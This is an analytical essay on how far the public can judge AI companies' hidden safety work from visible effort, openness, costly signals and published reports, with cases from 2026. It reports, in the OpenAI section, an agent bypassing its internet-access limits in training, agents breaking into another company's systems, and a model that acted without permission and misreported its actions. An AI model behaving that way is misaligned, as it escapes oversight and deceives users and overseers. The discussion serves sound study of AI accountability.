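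The illusion depends partly on the quality of the result. Visible effort did not help a dating site that returned poor matches. A user who watches a site search hard and then sees a bad match has reason to conclude that the site cannot do better, whereas a user of an instant site might blame a hasty search.

The best field evidence comes from Boston, where residents use a phone app to report potholes, graffiti and broken playground equipment to the city. In September 2014 the city changed the app so that users could receive photographs of their requests being dealt with. The published version of *Surfacing the Submerged State* (Buell, Porter and Norton, 2021) compared users who received photographs with users who did not. Over the next 13 months, those who received them filed 60 per cent more requests, in 38 per cent more categories. The increase lasted for 11 months after the first photograph.

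The researchers relied on a change that the city had made to its own app, not a randomised experiment. Filing a request is also different from trusting the city, since a resident who gets a photograph of a mended swing has learned that the app works and has good reason to use it again. The photograph is evidence of a result as well as of effort. Past results also mattered, as the increase was greatest among users whose earlier requests the city had handled at least moderately well.

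To measure trust itself, the researchers used a website that mapped residents' requests and the city's responses. People who used it became 14 per cent more trusting of the city government and 12 per cent more supportive of it. Another group, who also saw the growing backlog of unmet requests, were no more or less trusting than people who had seen none of this information.

People who saw only the work trusted the city more than people who were shown nothing, but also showing the backlog removed that gain. The result is often described as good news for candour because trust did not fall below the level among people shown nothing. However, the test was small. The 2017 version of the study reports 125 participants divided among three versions of the website, or roughly 42 for each. Groups of that size are large enough to detect only fairly large differences, so the study could have missed a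 modest loss of trust.

The 2017 version also describes an experiment that gives more reason to doubt that visible work leads to well-placed trust. Buell and colleagues showed 554 Americans one of two five-minute videos. One was an animation of an imaginary place called Anytown, in which the government builds roads and schools, cleans up pollution and inspects restaurants. The other was an excerpt from a computer game. Anytown viewers reported more trust in government, thought its spending less wasteful and were more willing to pay higher taxes for more domestic spending.

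The animation may have reminded viewers of real services they had taken for granted. Buell and colleagues intended this, and they cite surveys in which many people who use government programmes deny doing so. But the video contained no evidence about how well any actual government performs. An AI company could raise trust in itself with a similar film about an imaginary testing team, whether or not its real team was any good.

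Boston's approach has a fair equivalent in AI. A company could keep a public list of jailbreaks that users have reported, marking each as fixed or open. Users could retry the fixed ones, just as a resident can go and look at a repaired pothole. This would work only for faults that are safe to publish, and users would learn little from it about safeguards against catastrophe, because the company has no completed repair to show them.

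### Openness by AI companies

The study closest to this section's question is Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho's *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (2025). In February 2024, the researchers recruited 600 people in Singapore through Telegram groups and had them rate descriptions of unnamed AI companies. Each description had five sentences, each covering a different aspect of the company at one of three levels.

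Five aspects with three levels each make 243 possible companies, too many for one person to rate, so the researchers divided them into nine sets of 27. Each participant first rated 13 practice descriptions, without knowing that they were practice, and then one of the sets. The 600 participants' ratings of these sets gave 16,200 ratings for the main analysis. The table shows how much each level raised a company's rating compared with the lowest level of the same aspect.

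| Aspect | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No explanations of how the technology works | Selective explanations (+0.873) | Full explanations (+1.817) |
| Benevolence | Does not envision benefits for society or act on customer feedback | Envisions benefits but does not act on feedback (+0.689) | Envisions benefits and uses feedback to guide development (+1.524) |
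| Standards | Internal standards | National industry standards (+0.473) | International industry standards (+0.619) |
| Training data | A small amount from public sources | A large amount from public sources (+0.430) | A small amount designed for the task (+0.021) |
| Reliability | Performs in standard settings | Also performs in certain complex settings (+0.123) | Also performs in a variety of complex settings (+0.140) |

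The article does not give the end points of the rating scale, so readers cannot tell whether 1.817 points is a large part of it, but they can compare the numbers with one another. A company at the lowest level of every aspect had an expected rating of 2.865. Adding the largest gain for each aspect raises the expected rating to about 7.4. Full explanations account for about two-fifths of that increase, and reliability for about 3 per cent. The figure for specially designed data was too close to zero to count as an effect.

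In a later part of the experiment, participants chose between pairs of companies. Each company was at the middle level on every aspect except one, and that aspect was different for each company in the pair. When these aspects were at their highest level, participants chose the company with full explanations 72 per cent of the time on average, and the company with the most reliable technology 38 per cent of the time. They also preferred the company with full explanations to the most benevolent one, by 57.5 to 42.5 per cent. When the aspects were at their lowest level, participants chose the company that explained nothing least often, at 37 per cent of the time.

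### Does the explanation have to make sense?

Prissé and colleagues infer that a company gains trust by explaining its technology in public, whether or not people can follow the explanation. Participants gave much higher ratings to companies described as providing explanations, even though the descriptions did not suggest that participants would understand them. The researchers think people may expect others in society to examine the technology, and may plan to base their own trust on what those others say.

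Openness may reassure people who don't check the work themselves, because someone competent could catch a false claim. Few people read the full accounts of a listed company, for example, but they may feel safer knowing that analysts can. Feeling reassured would be sensible only if competent people actually looked.

But the experiment does not establish the inference. Explaining something usually means trying to make it understood, so participants may have imagined explanations they could follow. The researchers say they assumed in their design that companies could communicate effectively with consumers. They did not vary how clear the explanations were or ask participants whether they expected to understand them. A test would compare a company that publishes a plain summary with one that publishes only technical documents, and then vary whether outside experts had read them.

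Participants also never saw an explanation. The researchers told them in one sentence that the company provided one, so they had no reason to doubt it. Outside an experiment, people would usually hear this claim from the company and would first have to decide whether to believe it.

The distinction between selective and full explanations matters more for real companies than the headline figure. Companies publish system cards, which are closer to selective explanations, although Prissé and colleagues thought "no explanations" described the AI industry at the time. Since some secrecy about safeguards is justified, a responsible company may be unable to offer full explanations. The gain for selective explanations was 0.873, slightly less than half the gain for full ones.

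The study has other limits as a guide to trust in safety work. Its participants were volunteers from online groups, with an average age of 32, and the researchers think the sample probably had a higher share of students than the general population. The companies in the study also lacked the names and histories that real companies have. None of the five aspects covered testing for dangerous abilities, security against theft or decisions to hold back a model.

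"Reliability" referred to the range of settings the technology could handle, and even at the lowest level the technology performed its tasks in standard settings. The small effect of reliability therefore means that people cared little about extra versatility, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, they expected to use the technology only for ordinary purposes. It does not mean that people care little whether an AI model is safe.

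A more recent experiment, Xu and Dong's *The responsibility to inform* (2026), did show people a company's own words. The researchers invented a company called BrightPathAI and wrote two versions of a blog post for it. The open version described the data behind the company's models, its independent ethics board and a way to appeal, admitted known limitations, and linked to user forums. The vague version praised the product and promised responsible innovation without details. In August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 270 people in the United States and 275 in China to read one of the two versions.

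American readers of the open post rated the company's accountability about 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale than readers of the vague post did, and their readiness to use its product was about two-thirds of a point higher. In both countries, Xu and Dong linked this readiness to how informative and accountable the company seemed, but not to how far it seemed to let the public take part. In the Singapore study, by contrast, acting on feedback was one of the strongest influences. However, the studies measured different things, and a link to a forum may impress people less than a statement that the company has acted on customers' feedback.

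Because the open post combined many features, the experiment cannot show which of them caused the effect. The ethics board may have mattered a lot, and the admission of limitations may have helped, hurt or made no difference. People also rated the company's openness and their own readiness in the same questionnaire, so a good overall impression could have raised both ratings.

Still, readers saw the company as considerably more accountable when it gave a specific description of its ethics board. Both the company and the board were made up, so the description was all readers had to go on. Specific claims are easier to check than vague ones, so a company takes some risk if it makes false ones. But most readers will not check them, and they have no way to check claims about much safety work.

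### What carries over to safety work

In most of the experiments on effort, people saw the result or were told what it was. They read the poem, received the list of flights or learned that 96 per cent of the widgets worked. The public has no such information about the most important safety work, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

Kruger's experiment with the armour suggests that the effect would be stronger for AI safety work, because people relied more on effort when they could not judge quality. The Boston app suggests that it would be weaker, because photographs had the largest effect on residents who already knew from experience that the city responded, and no one has such experience of a safeguard against a biological attack. The armour result is closer to the public's situation because the quality was hard to see, but it comes from one laboratory experiment on an art object.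 Although the Boston result reflects real behaviour over many months, it concerns repairs that anyone can inspect. Neither is a strong basis for predicting how people would judge a system card.

Reciprocity probably applies less well to AI companies' safety work. A travel site searches for a flight that the customer asked for, and Boston fixes a pothole that a resident reported. An AI company tests its models on everyone's behalf, including people who never asked for the models. Someone who thinks the company created the danger may feel no gratitude when it works hard to contain it.

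People may also discount effort that a company reports about itself. Participants in the widget studies had no reason to doubt what the researchers told them about how hard Mark worked, but AI companies have a more suspicious audience. The BrightPathAI experiment suggests that a company's own account can still have an effect, though that company had no track record for readers to hold against it.

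No published experiment appears to have varied how much of an AI company's safety effort people see while holding its real safety fixed. The two experiments on invented companies varied openness, but those companies had no real safety work. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar experiment from April 2026. It assigned 635 Chinese adults to conditions that differed in whether a risk from AI was visible and in which of six sources, including AI companies, reported it. It did not vary whether people could see the work of preventing that risk.

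The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe a company's filter for blocking attempts to get help with a weapon, and tell some participants that the company spent six months on it and others that it spent two weeks. They would also tell half of each group that the filter stops 95 per cent of attempts. If the six months raised trust only among people who did not know the figure, they would be using effort as a substitute for a result they could not see, which is reasonable if the company is telling the truth about its effort. If it raised trust just as much among people who did know, they would be giving the company credit for extra time that had not made the filter more effective.

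## When does a visible safety measure reveal anything about the hidden work?

Visible effort and openness can win trust for a company whose hidden work is poor. A visible measure is evidence about the hidden work only if careful companies are more likely to take it than careless ones. Economists first developed a theory of when this happens to explain how employers choose among job applicants whose ability they cannot see.

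In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined two groups of workers. Workers in one group each produce goods worth 1, and workers in the other each produce goods worth 2. Employers cannot tell them apart before hiring, but they can see how much education each applicant has. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, perhaps because they find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to get a raise of 1, so he doesn't get the education. A more productive worker would spend only 0.75 for the same raise, so he does. Employers can then use education to tell the two groups apart, even if it made no one better at the job.

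Education is a costly signal here, meaning an act that observers can learn from because it would be too expensive for a sender without the claimed quality. The cost must differ between the two groups. If education cost both groups 0.75, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing.

### Careful and careless companies

Suppose one AI company is careful and another is careless, and the public cannot tell which is which. A good reputation for safety would be worth 10 to either of them, through sales, recruitment or gentler regulation. Publishing a safety policy costs either company 1, so both publish one and the public learns nothing from it. Admitting an inspector costs the careful company 4, mostly in staff time, but it costs the careless company 15, because it must repair or explain the faults the inspector finds. Only the careful company admits the inspector, so the public can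 now tell them apart.

A safety measure distinguishes the careful company from the careless one only if the gain in trust is worth more than the measure costs the careful company and less than it costs the careless one. The inspection costs them 4 and 15 respectively, so it works for any gain between those figures. If the gain rises to 20, perhaps because a large government contract depends on a reputation for safety, the careless company will also admit the inspector, and the public will be no better informed than before the inspections. The public may still be safer if the careless company spends its 15 on repairs rather than on hiding the faults.

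This assumes that observers give the same credit for an inspection even after careless companies begin to admit inspectors, but a more alert public would give less. Suppose that 30 per cent of companies are careful, and that a company gains 20 if the public is certain it is careful and proportionally less if the public is unsure. If every company admitted an inspector, each would gain only 6, and careless companies would not pay 15 for that. They would drop out until the gain rose to 15. About one careless company in seven would then still admit an inspector, and the public could be 75 per cent sure that an inspected company was careful. The inspection would still be informative, but not as informative as it was when trust was worth less to companies.

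Competition can also lead a careful company to refuse inspection. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which applies signalling theory to companies' claims of good intent, raises the possibility that even well-meaning AI companies cannot afford better practices while their competitors do without them. If a delay for inspection let a competitor take the careful company's customers, the inspection might cost it 12 instead of 4. That would exceed the gain of 10, so neither company would admit the inspector, and the public would be wrong to treat a refusal as proof of carelessness.

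Society can also lose more from a signal than it gains. *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, Autor's lecture notes on Spence's model, makes this point about information that people pay to disclose. Workers in Spence's model may spend years on a diploma that makes nobody more productive. An inspection can be more useful than such a diploma because the inspector may find a fault that the company would have missed.

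### How far to change one's mind

Few real safety measures perfectly distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The cost of a measure varies from company to company, and outsiders have to guess it. They can still estimate what share of careful companies and what share of careless ones would take the measure, then use Bayes' rule to work out how much it should change their opinion of a company that takes it.

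Take 100 companies, of which 30 are careful. Someone who knows nothing else about a company should give it a 30 per cent chance of being careful. If 90 per cent of the careful companies and 60 per cent of the careless ones take a measure, then 27 careful and 42 careless companies take it. The chance that any one of these 69 companies is careful is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39, or 39 per cent.

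If only 10 per cent of the careless companies take the measure, 27 careful and 7 careless companies take it, and the chance that a company taking it is careful rises to 79 per cent. The careful companies behave the same way in both cases. To judge a measure, an observer therefore needs to know how a careless company would have acted, and cannot learn this from an announcement by a company that calls itself careful.

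When most companies take a safety measure, declining it can be more informative than taking it. In the first case, 3 careful and 28 careless companies decline the measure, so a company that declines has about a 10 per cent chance of being careful. Taking the measure raises a company's chance of being careful by 9 percentage points, while declining it lowers that chance by 20.

Several weak signals can add up if they are independent. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a company is careful at 30 per cent. If the company takes two independent measures, each taken by 90 per cent of careful companies and 60 per cent of careless ones, that chance rises to 49 per cent. But if it publishes a policy and opens a safety institute in the same week because a minister demanded both, the observer should count them as little more than one signal.

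### Four kinds of cost

In 2023 CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, applied a list of four kinds of costly signal to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions*. The list came from the study of international relations, where a government may want to convince a rival that a threat or promise is sincere. The table adds how a careless AI company could use each kind to look careful.

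| Kind | When the sender pays | Example from CSET | How a careless company could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A public commitment to test AI models | Promise something vague, or rewrite the promise later |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | Large investments in testing facilities | Build the facility and ignore its results |
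| Installment costs | In the future, as it keeps the measure going | Sustained verification of AI systems | Begin, then stop when public attention fades |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it can earn some back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Invest only for the commercial benefit |

The report also discussed Anthropic, which had delayed its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. CSET's researchers took this as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the hasty corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused, and they counted the delay as an installment cost. One of them, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so praising a competitor went against her apparent interest. But a company might also delay a release because its product isn't ready.

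Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested the four kinds in experiments. All four could make a sender more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did when costs were low. This is surprising because an expense the sender can earn back looks like less of a sacrifice. One possible explanation is that a sincere sender earns back more. For example, a company that builds tools for studying the inside of its models recovers more of the money if it uses them.

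Quek's experiments tested whether people believed signals between states. People can also believe a signal that careless companies can easily send, so the results are better evidence of what persuades an audience than of what should persuade it.

### Rewarding the visible part

In the examples so far, a company's hidden work stays the same whichever visible measures it takes. In practice, rewards for visible measures can change the hidden work. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

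In the simplest version, the employee is willing to work 40 hours a week and does not mind how she divides them between two tasks. On a fixed wage, she will divide them as her employer asks. If the employer then offers a bonus for the task it can measure, however small, she gains by moving every hour to that task, so the measured task improves and the other stops getting done. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their employees respond strongly to incentives. A familiar example is a school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores and gets less teaching of anything the test leaves out.

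An AI company's safety staff could face the same choice. Suppose a team can either run tests for a system card or read the logs of a model that only employees use. If journalists and customers reward the company for its test results, managers have a reason to move people from the logs to the tests. The system card gets longer, and trust in the company may grow while its hidden work gets worse. Gregory feared a similar goal displacement in New Zealand's public service, though there the pressure came from a minister's targets rather than readers' approval.

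The argument depends on visible and hidden safety work competing for the same people or money. But work on one safety task can also help with another. Engineers who test a model for publication may find a fault in its training, in which case the reward for publishing also supports hidden work. Employees also do much unmeasured work because they think it matters. Outsiders have little information on how AI companies divide their staff between published and unpublished safety work, so they cannot tell whether visible work takes more from hidden work than it adds.

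### An experiment on hidden quality

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter ran an experiment on what sellers do when buyers cannot judge what they need. They had 936 students play buyers and sellers in a market for a credence good. Each buyer had a minor or a serious problem, with equal probability, and only the seller learned which. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 and a major one 6. The major treatment solved either problem, but the minor one solved only a minor problem. A buyer whose problem was solved received 10, minus the price. Any buyer or seller who refused to trade or found no partner received 1.6.

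The researchers varied four conditions, which made 16 versions of the market. Each group played 16 rounds. Under liability, sellers had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. Under verifiability, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so a seller could not charge for a major treatment after providing a minor one. Under reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Under competition, buyers could choose among four sellers.

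The table shows results from eight of the versions. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved. Undertreatment is the share of treated buyers with a serious problem who received only the minor treatment.

| Conditions | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
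| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | Impossible |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 46% | 36% |

Standard theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough to make the market work well. Liability worked about as well as predicted, but verifiability alone made almost no difference. In theory, sellers under verifiability should set prices that earn them the same profit on both treatments, so they have no reason to cheat. Instead, about 95 per cent of the prices they set made the minor treatment more profitable.

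Verifiability in this market resembles a truthful system card, from which the reader learns which tests the company ran but not whether a careful company would have run more. On this evidence, accurate disclosure does not stop a seller from doing too little. Verifiability helped more when combined with reputation and competition, but over a third of buyers with serious problems still got the minor treatment.

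When buyers could recognise sellers, more of them traded, yet sellers were no less likely to undertreat them. Buyers in this version earned 0.75 per round on average, less than half what they would have got by staying out of the market. The researchers suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made buyers too trusting. Even with no protections at all, 27 per cent of sellers provided the right treatment in every round, but buyers could not reliably identify them in advance.

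Outside the laboratory, liability is weaker because it applies only after a harm. The students also learned after each round whether the treatment had worked, feedback that the public lacks. Buyers who had just been undertreated traded in the next round 32 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for buyers who had been treated adequately.

### OpenAI's pause and the shelved model

In September 2026, OpenAI took two measures that seem expensive. On 25 September it reported that an AI agent had bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. It then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Three days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October.

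A pause delays a company relative to its competitors and may leave very expensive computers idle. How much OpenAI lost depends on how long the pause lasted, what it covered and whether the company used the computers for other work. Outsiders can't verify any of this, and press accounts differ on what stopped. Mint describes a halt to training, evaluation and the use of tools, while The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes a temporary halt to training on tasks that involve external tools.

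OpenAI's announcement of the pause is probably better evidence of care than the pause itself. A company that cannot control its own agents has a selfish reason to stop them, since they run on its computers and could damage its business, and it can do so without telling the public. The agent was in an internal training run, so OpenAI could have repaired the fault and continued without telling anyone, which on a favourable reading is what a careless company would have done. A sceptic might say that OpenAI had little choice by then, because its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer and one more incident would have looked much worse if it had leaked.

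Outsiders know more about why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it carried on without asking permission or did not accurately disclose its actions. Jain also said it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal notes that the report did not identify them.

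OpenAI gave up something by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The news came a day before its annual developer conference. Jain described a trade-off, and the new model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at persisting with difficult tasks. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue that the newer model would have earned. It will recover part of that revenue if it repairs the model and releases it a few months later.

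A careless company might well have made the same decision, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A customer who asks it to tidy a database could lose the data and receive a false report, so any company that wanted to keep its customers would hesitate to sell it. OpenAI's decision would be much stronger evidence of care if the model had served customers well and endangered only other people, because a careless company would then have had a strong reason to release it. The share of careless companies that would have made the same decision is probably closer to 60 per cent than to 10 per cent.

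Outsiders can't confirm that the model did not come out in October until the month is over, and even then they would have to take OpenAI's word for the test results and the original plan. The Free Press Journal calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. That rarity doesn't show that only a careful company would have made the decision, because other companies may never have had a model with these faults, or may have shelved one without telling anybody.

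### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. The company gave around 50 trusted organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. According to the news article *Too dangerous to release*, Anthropic said the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

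By withholding the model, Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, and the amount is hard to estimate. But in a risk report, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview, the restricted version, as "used heavily within Anthropic" for coding, generating data and other work, and says that certain customers had access. Anthropic could therefore use the model to build its next products while competitors could not study it. The delay ended when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 along with Claude Fable 5, a version for the public with added safeguards.

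A careless company could have had commercial reasons to do the same, since announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is an effective advertisement for its ability. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, acknowledges that sceptics will see a publicity stunt and that such claims make customers eager for the release. CMS nevertheless thinks it would be naive to dismiss the warning, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, confirmed that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks.

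The institute's finding supports the claim that Mythos was dangerous. The favourable reading depends on that claim, because withholding a harmless model would have protected nobody. But the finding is not evidence of how much money Anthropic gave up or how well it guarded the model inside the company. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that cybersecurity experts agreed the model's abilities mattered, though not all of them accepted the most alarming claims.

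Critics also object that a restricted release prevents independent checking. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often disputes AI companies' claims, wrote that Mythos was probably less dangerous than reports suggested and recommended a critique by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity. His article *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a friend in cybersecurity who objected that Anthropic says it has a powerful model, "but you can’t evaluate it yourself".

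This objection applies to any company that withholds a model, whatever its motives. Open access to Mythos would have been reckless if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic said, but restricted access would have concealed any exaggeration. A sceptic and a supporter would both expect a closed model but disagree about what a trusted outsider with access would find, so that outsider's findings are better evidence than the decision to restrict the model. That is why a refusal by Anthropic in September attracted attention. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the company declined to let the AI Security Institute test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but it had worked with the institute before, and a company that stops accepting a check gives outsiders some reason to think less of it.

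Outsiders can more easily see the drawbacks of the safeguards on Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes filters that flag requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The model then refuses or passes the request to a weaker model, and users see a message when the weaker model answers. Anthropic itself warns that these precautions could reduce performance inappropriately. A biologist who keeps getting the weaker model can complain or move to a competitor, and researchers can count how often it happens. Because the filters could lose the company customers, a company that cared only about sales would want looser ones.

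Even so, some of the filters also protect Anthropic's business. These flag attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers) and requests for help building cutting-edge AI. Filters that turn away paying customers without hindering a competitor are better evidence of care for the public. A crude filter can block many biologists and still let a determined attacker through, so frequent refusals don't prove that the safeguards work.

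### A resignation before the equity vested

Employees can send costly signals too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving because of his fears about AI. He resigned after four months at Anthropic, where employees have to stay for six months to keep their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

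The timing counts against the common suspicion that people inside AI companies warn of dangerously powerful models because such talk makes the companies seem more valuable. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts Coxon with researchers who left other companies after years of work and had already cashed out their stock. Someone who did not believe the warning would have had good reason to wait another two months for the shares to vest. Outsiders cannot easily verify how much he gave up, since the press coverage does not value the shares and relies on his account of the vesting date. But Anthropic knows the terms of his contract and could have disputed a false account.

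Coxon's remaining shares in OpenAI and the publicity he received do not much weaken the evidence his resignation provides. The shares give him an interest in the industry's success, but he accused OpenAI as well as Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to promote them. His posts reached more than 100 million views, and that kind of attention can help a career, but he could have expected similar attention if he had resigned two months later with the equity.

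The resignation is therefore fairly good evidence that Coxon meant what he said. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because sincere people can be wrong about the future. It is also weak evidence that Anthropic neglects its safety work. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes a post in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Yet he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he worried about where the pressure to race would lead. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on The Wall Street Journal's, he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but thought that no company could develop such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

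A careful company may even be more likely than a careless one to lose staff in this way. Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety work, and that reputation will attract other people who worry about AI. Some of them will conclude that nobody should be building it. A careless company that hires people without such worries could go for years without a resignation over safety. If so, an outsider who counts resignations would wrongly judge the careless company to be the more careful one.

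Employees' accounts of the work can be more useful than their resignations. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and did not resign, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger is in a better position than almost anyone outside the company to know whether such a plan exists, and his employer had little to gain from the admission. A favourable reading is that a company that lets a senior researcher say this in public is less likely to be hiding something worse. A sceptic would answer that candour about an unsolved problem has not stopped Anthropic from building more powerful models.

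## Can outsiders judge the work from what the companies publish?

Few outsiders hear from employees such as Coxon and Hubinger. Most have to rely on what AI companies publish, mainly promises, policies and test results. Since 2025, several researchers have systematically reviewed these documents. They can check whether a company offers evidence that it kept a promise, whether its conclusions follow from its test results, and whether it has quietly changed its policy. But they cannot inspect the work itself, so they often cannot tell careless work from good work that a company has not described.

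### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for serious dangers and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their promises by the end of 2024.

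The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. A company got a point only if its own publications showed that it met the requirement. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

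OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent and Google at 76.7 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13.3 per cent. The average was about 53 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. (The article also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but 17 fits the companies' individual scores.) Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three possible points each.

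A company that scored zero may still protect its weights. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep the others without publishing anything. Describing its defences in detail could also help a thief. Some of the companies develop few models of their own, so they have little to guard.

High scores can mislead too. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such content got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation there impossible to detect.

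The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The members may be more careful, or they may document their work better with the help of the forum's technical reports. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish. A company with good but undocumented security could gain up to 10 percentage points by describing it, without making its weights any safer.

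### Do the test results support the conclusions?

In 2025, critics argued that most reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic contained plenty of test results but gave readers little reason to accept the companies' conclusions. The companies usually gave the scores, but seldom explained what score would be dangerous or showed that their testers had brought out the model's full ability.

OpenAI published the results of four biology tests for its model o3. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models could not yet give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, although they were close. It did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed it. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model with human experts. Anthropic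 mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what crossing them would mean.

The critics also doubted that the scores reflected what the models could do. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the model's success rate on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Google DeepMind first reported that a model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, with one attempt at each task. When it allowed several attempts, the model scored about 0.72. These mistakes made the models look less capable, and therefore safer, than they were.

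Honest testers can underestimate what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in the public log of changes to its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting good answers from a model. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, but readers could not independently confirm this.

During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to accept that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, so they now had to show that their safeguards would stop people from misusing the models or stealing the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic published fairly good evidence that their filters resisted attack, while Google DeepMind and xAI published much less. None of the four gave outsiders much evidence for its claims about preventing theft. These claims are also harder to check, because outsiders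 can try to get past the filters on a released model but cannot lawfully try to break into a company's computers.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its models now passed most of its quick tests for biological risk, so the tests could no longer support a strong argument that a model posed little such risk. Passing them was not strong evidence of high risk either. The company had supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish.

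Anthropic thus accepted part of the critics' case. It could explain its reasoning more fully, but that won't make up for tests that cannot settle the question.

### Changes that companies do not announce

Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has changed its promises, because they can compare the old text with the new. Few people do, and most rely on the company's summary of the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much those summaries leave out.

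Zhu collected the public versions of 12 companies' safety frameworks, 43 texts in all, along with each company's announcements and lists of changes. Seven companies had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions and recorded whether each was kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, when it applied or how strongly it bound the company.

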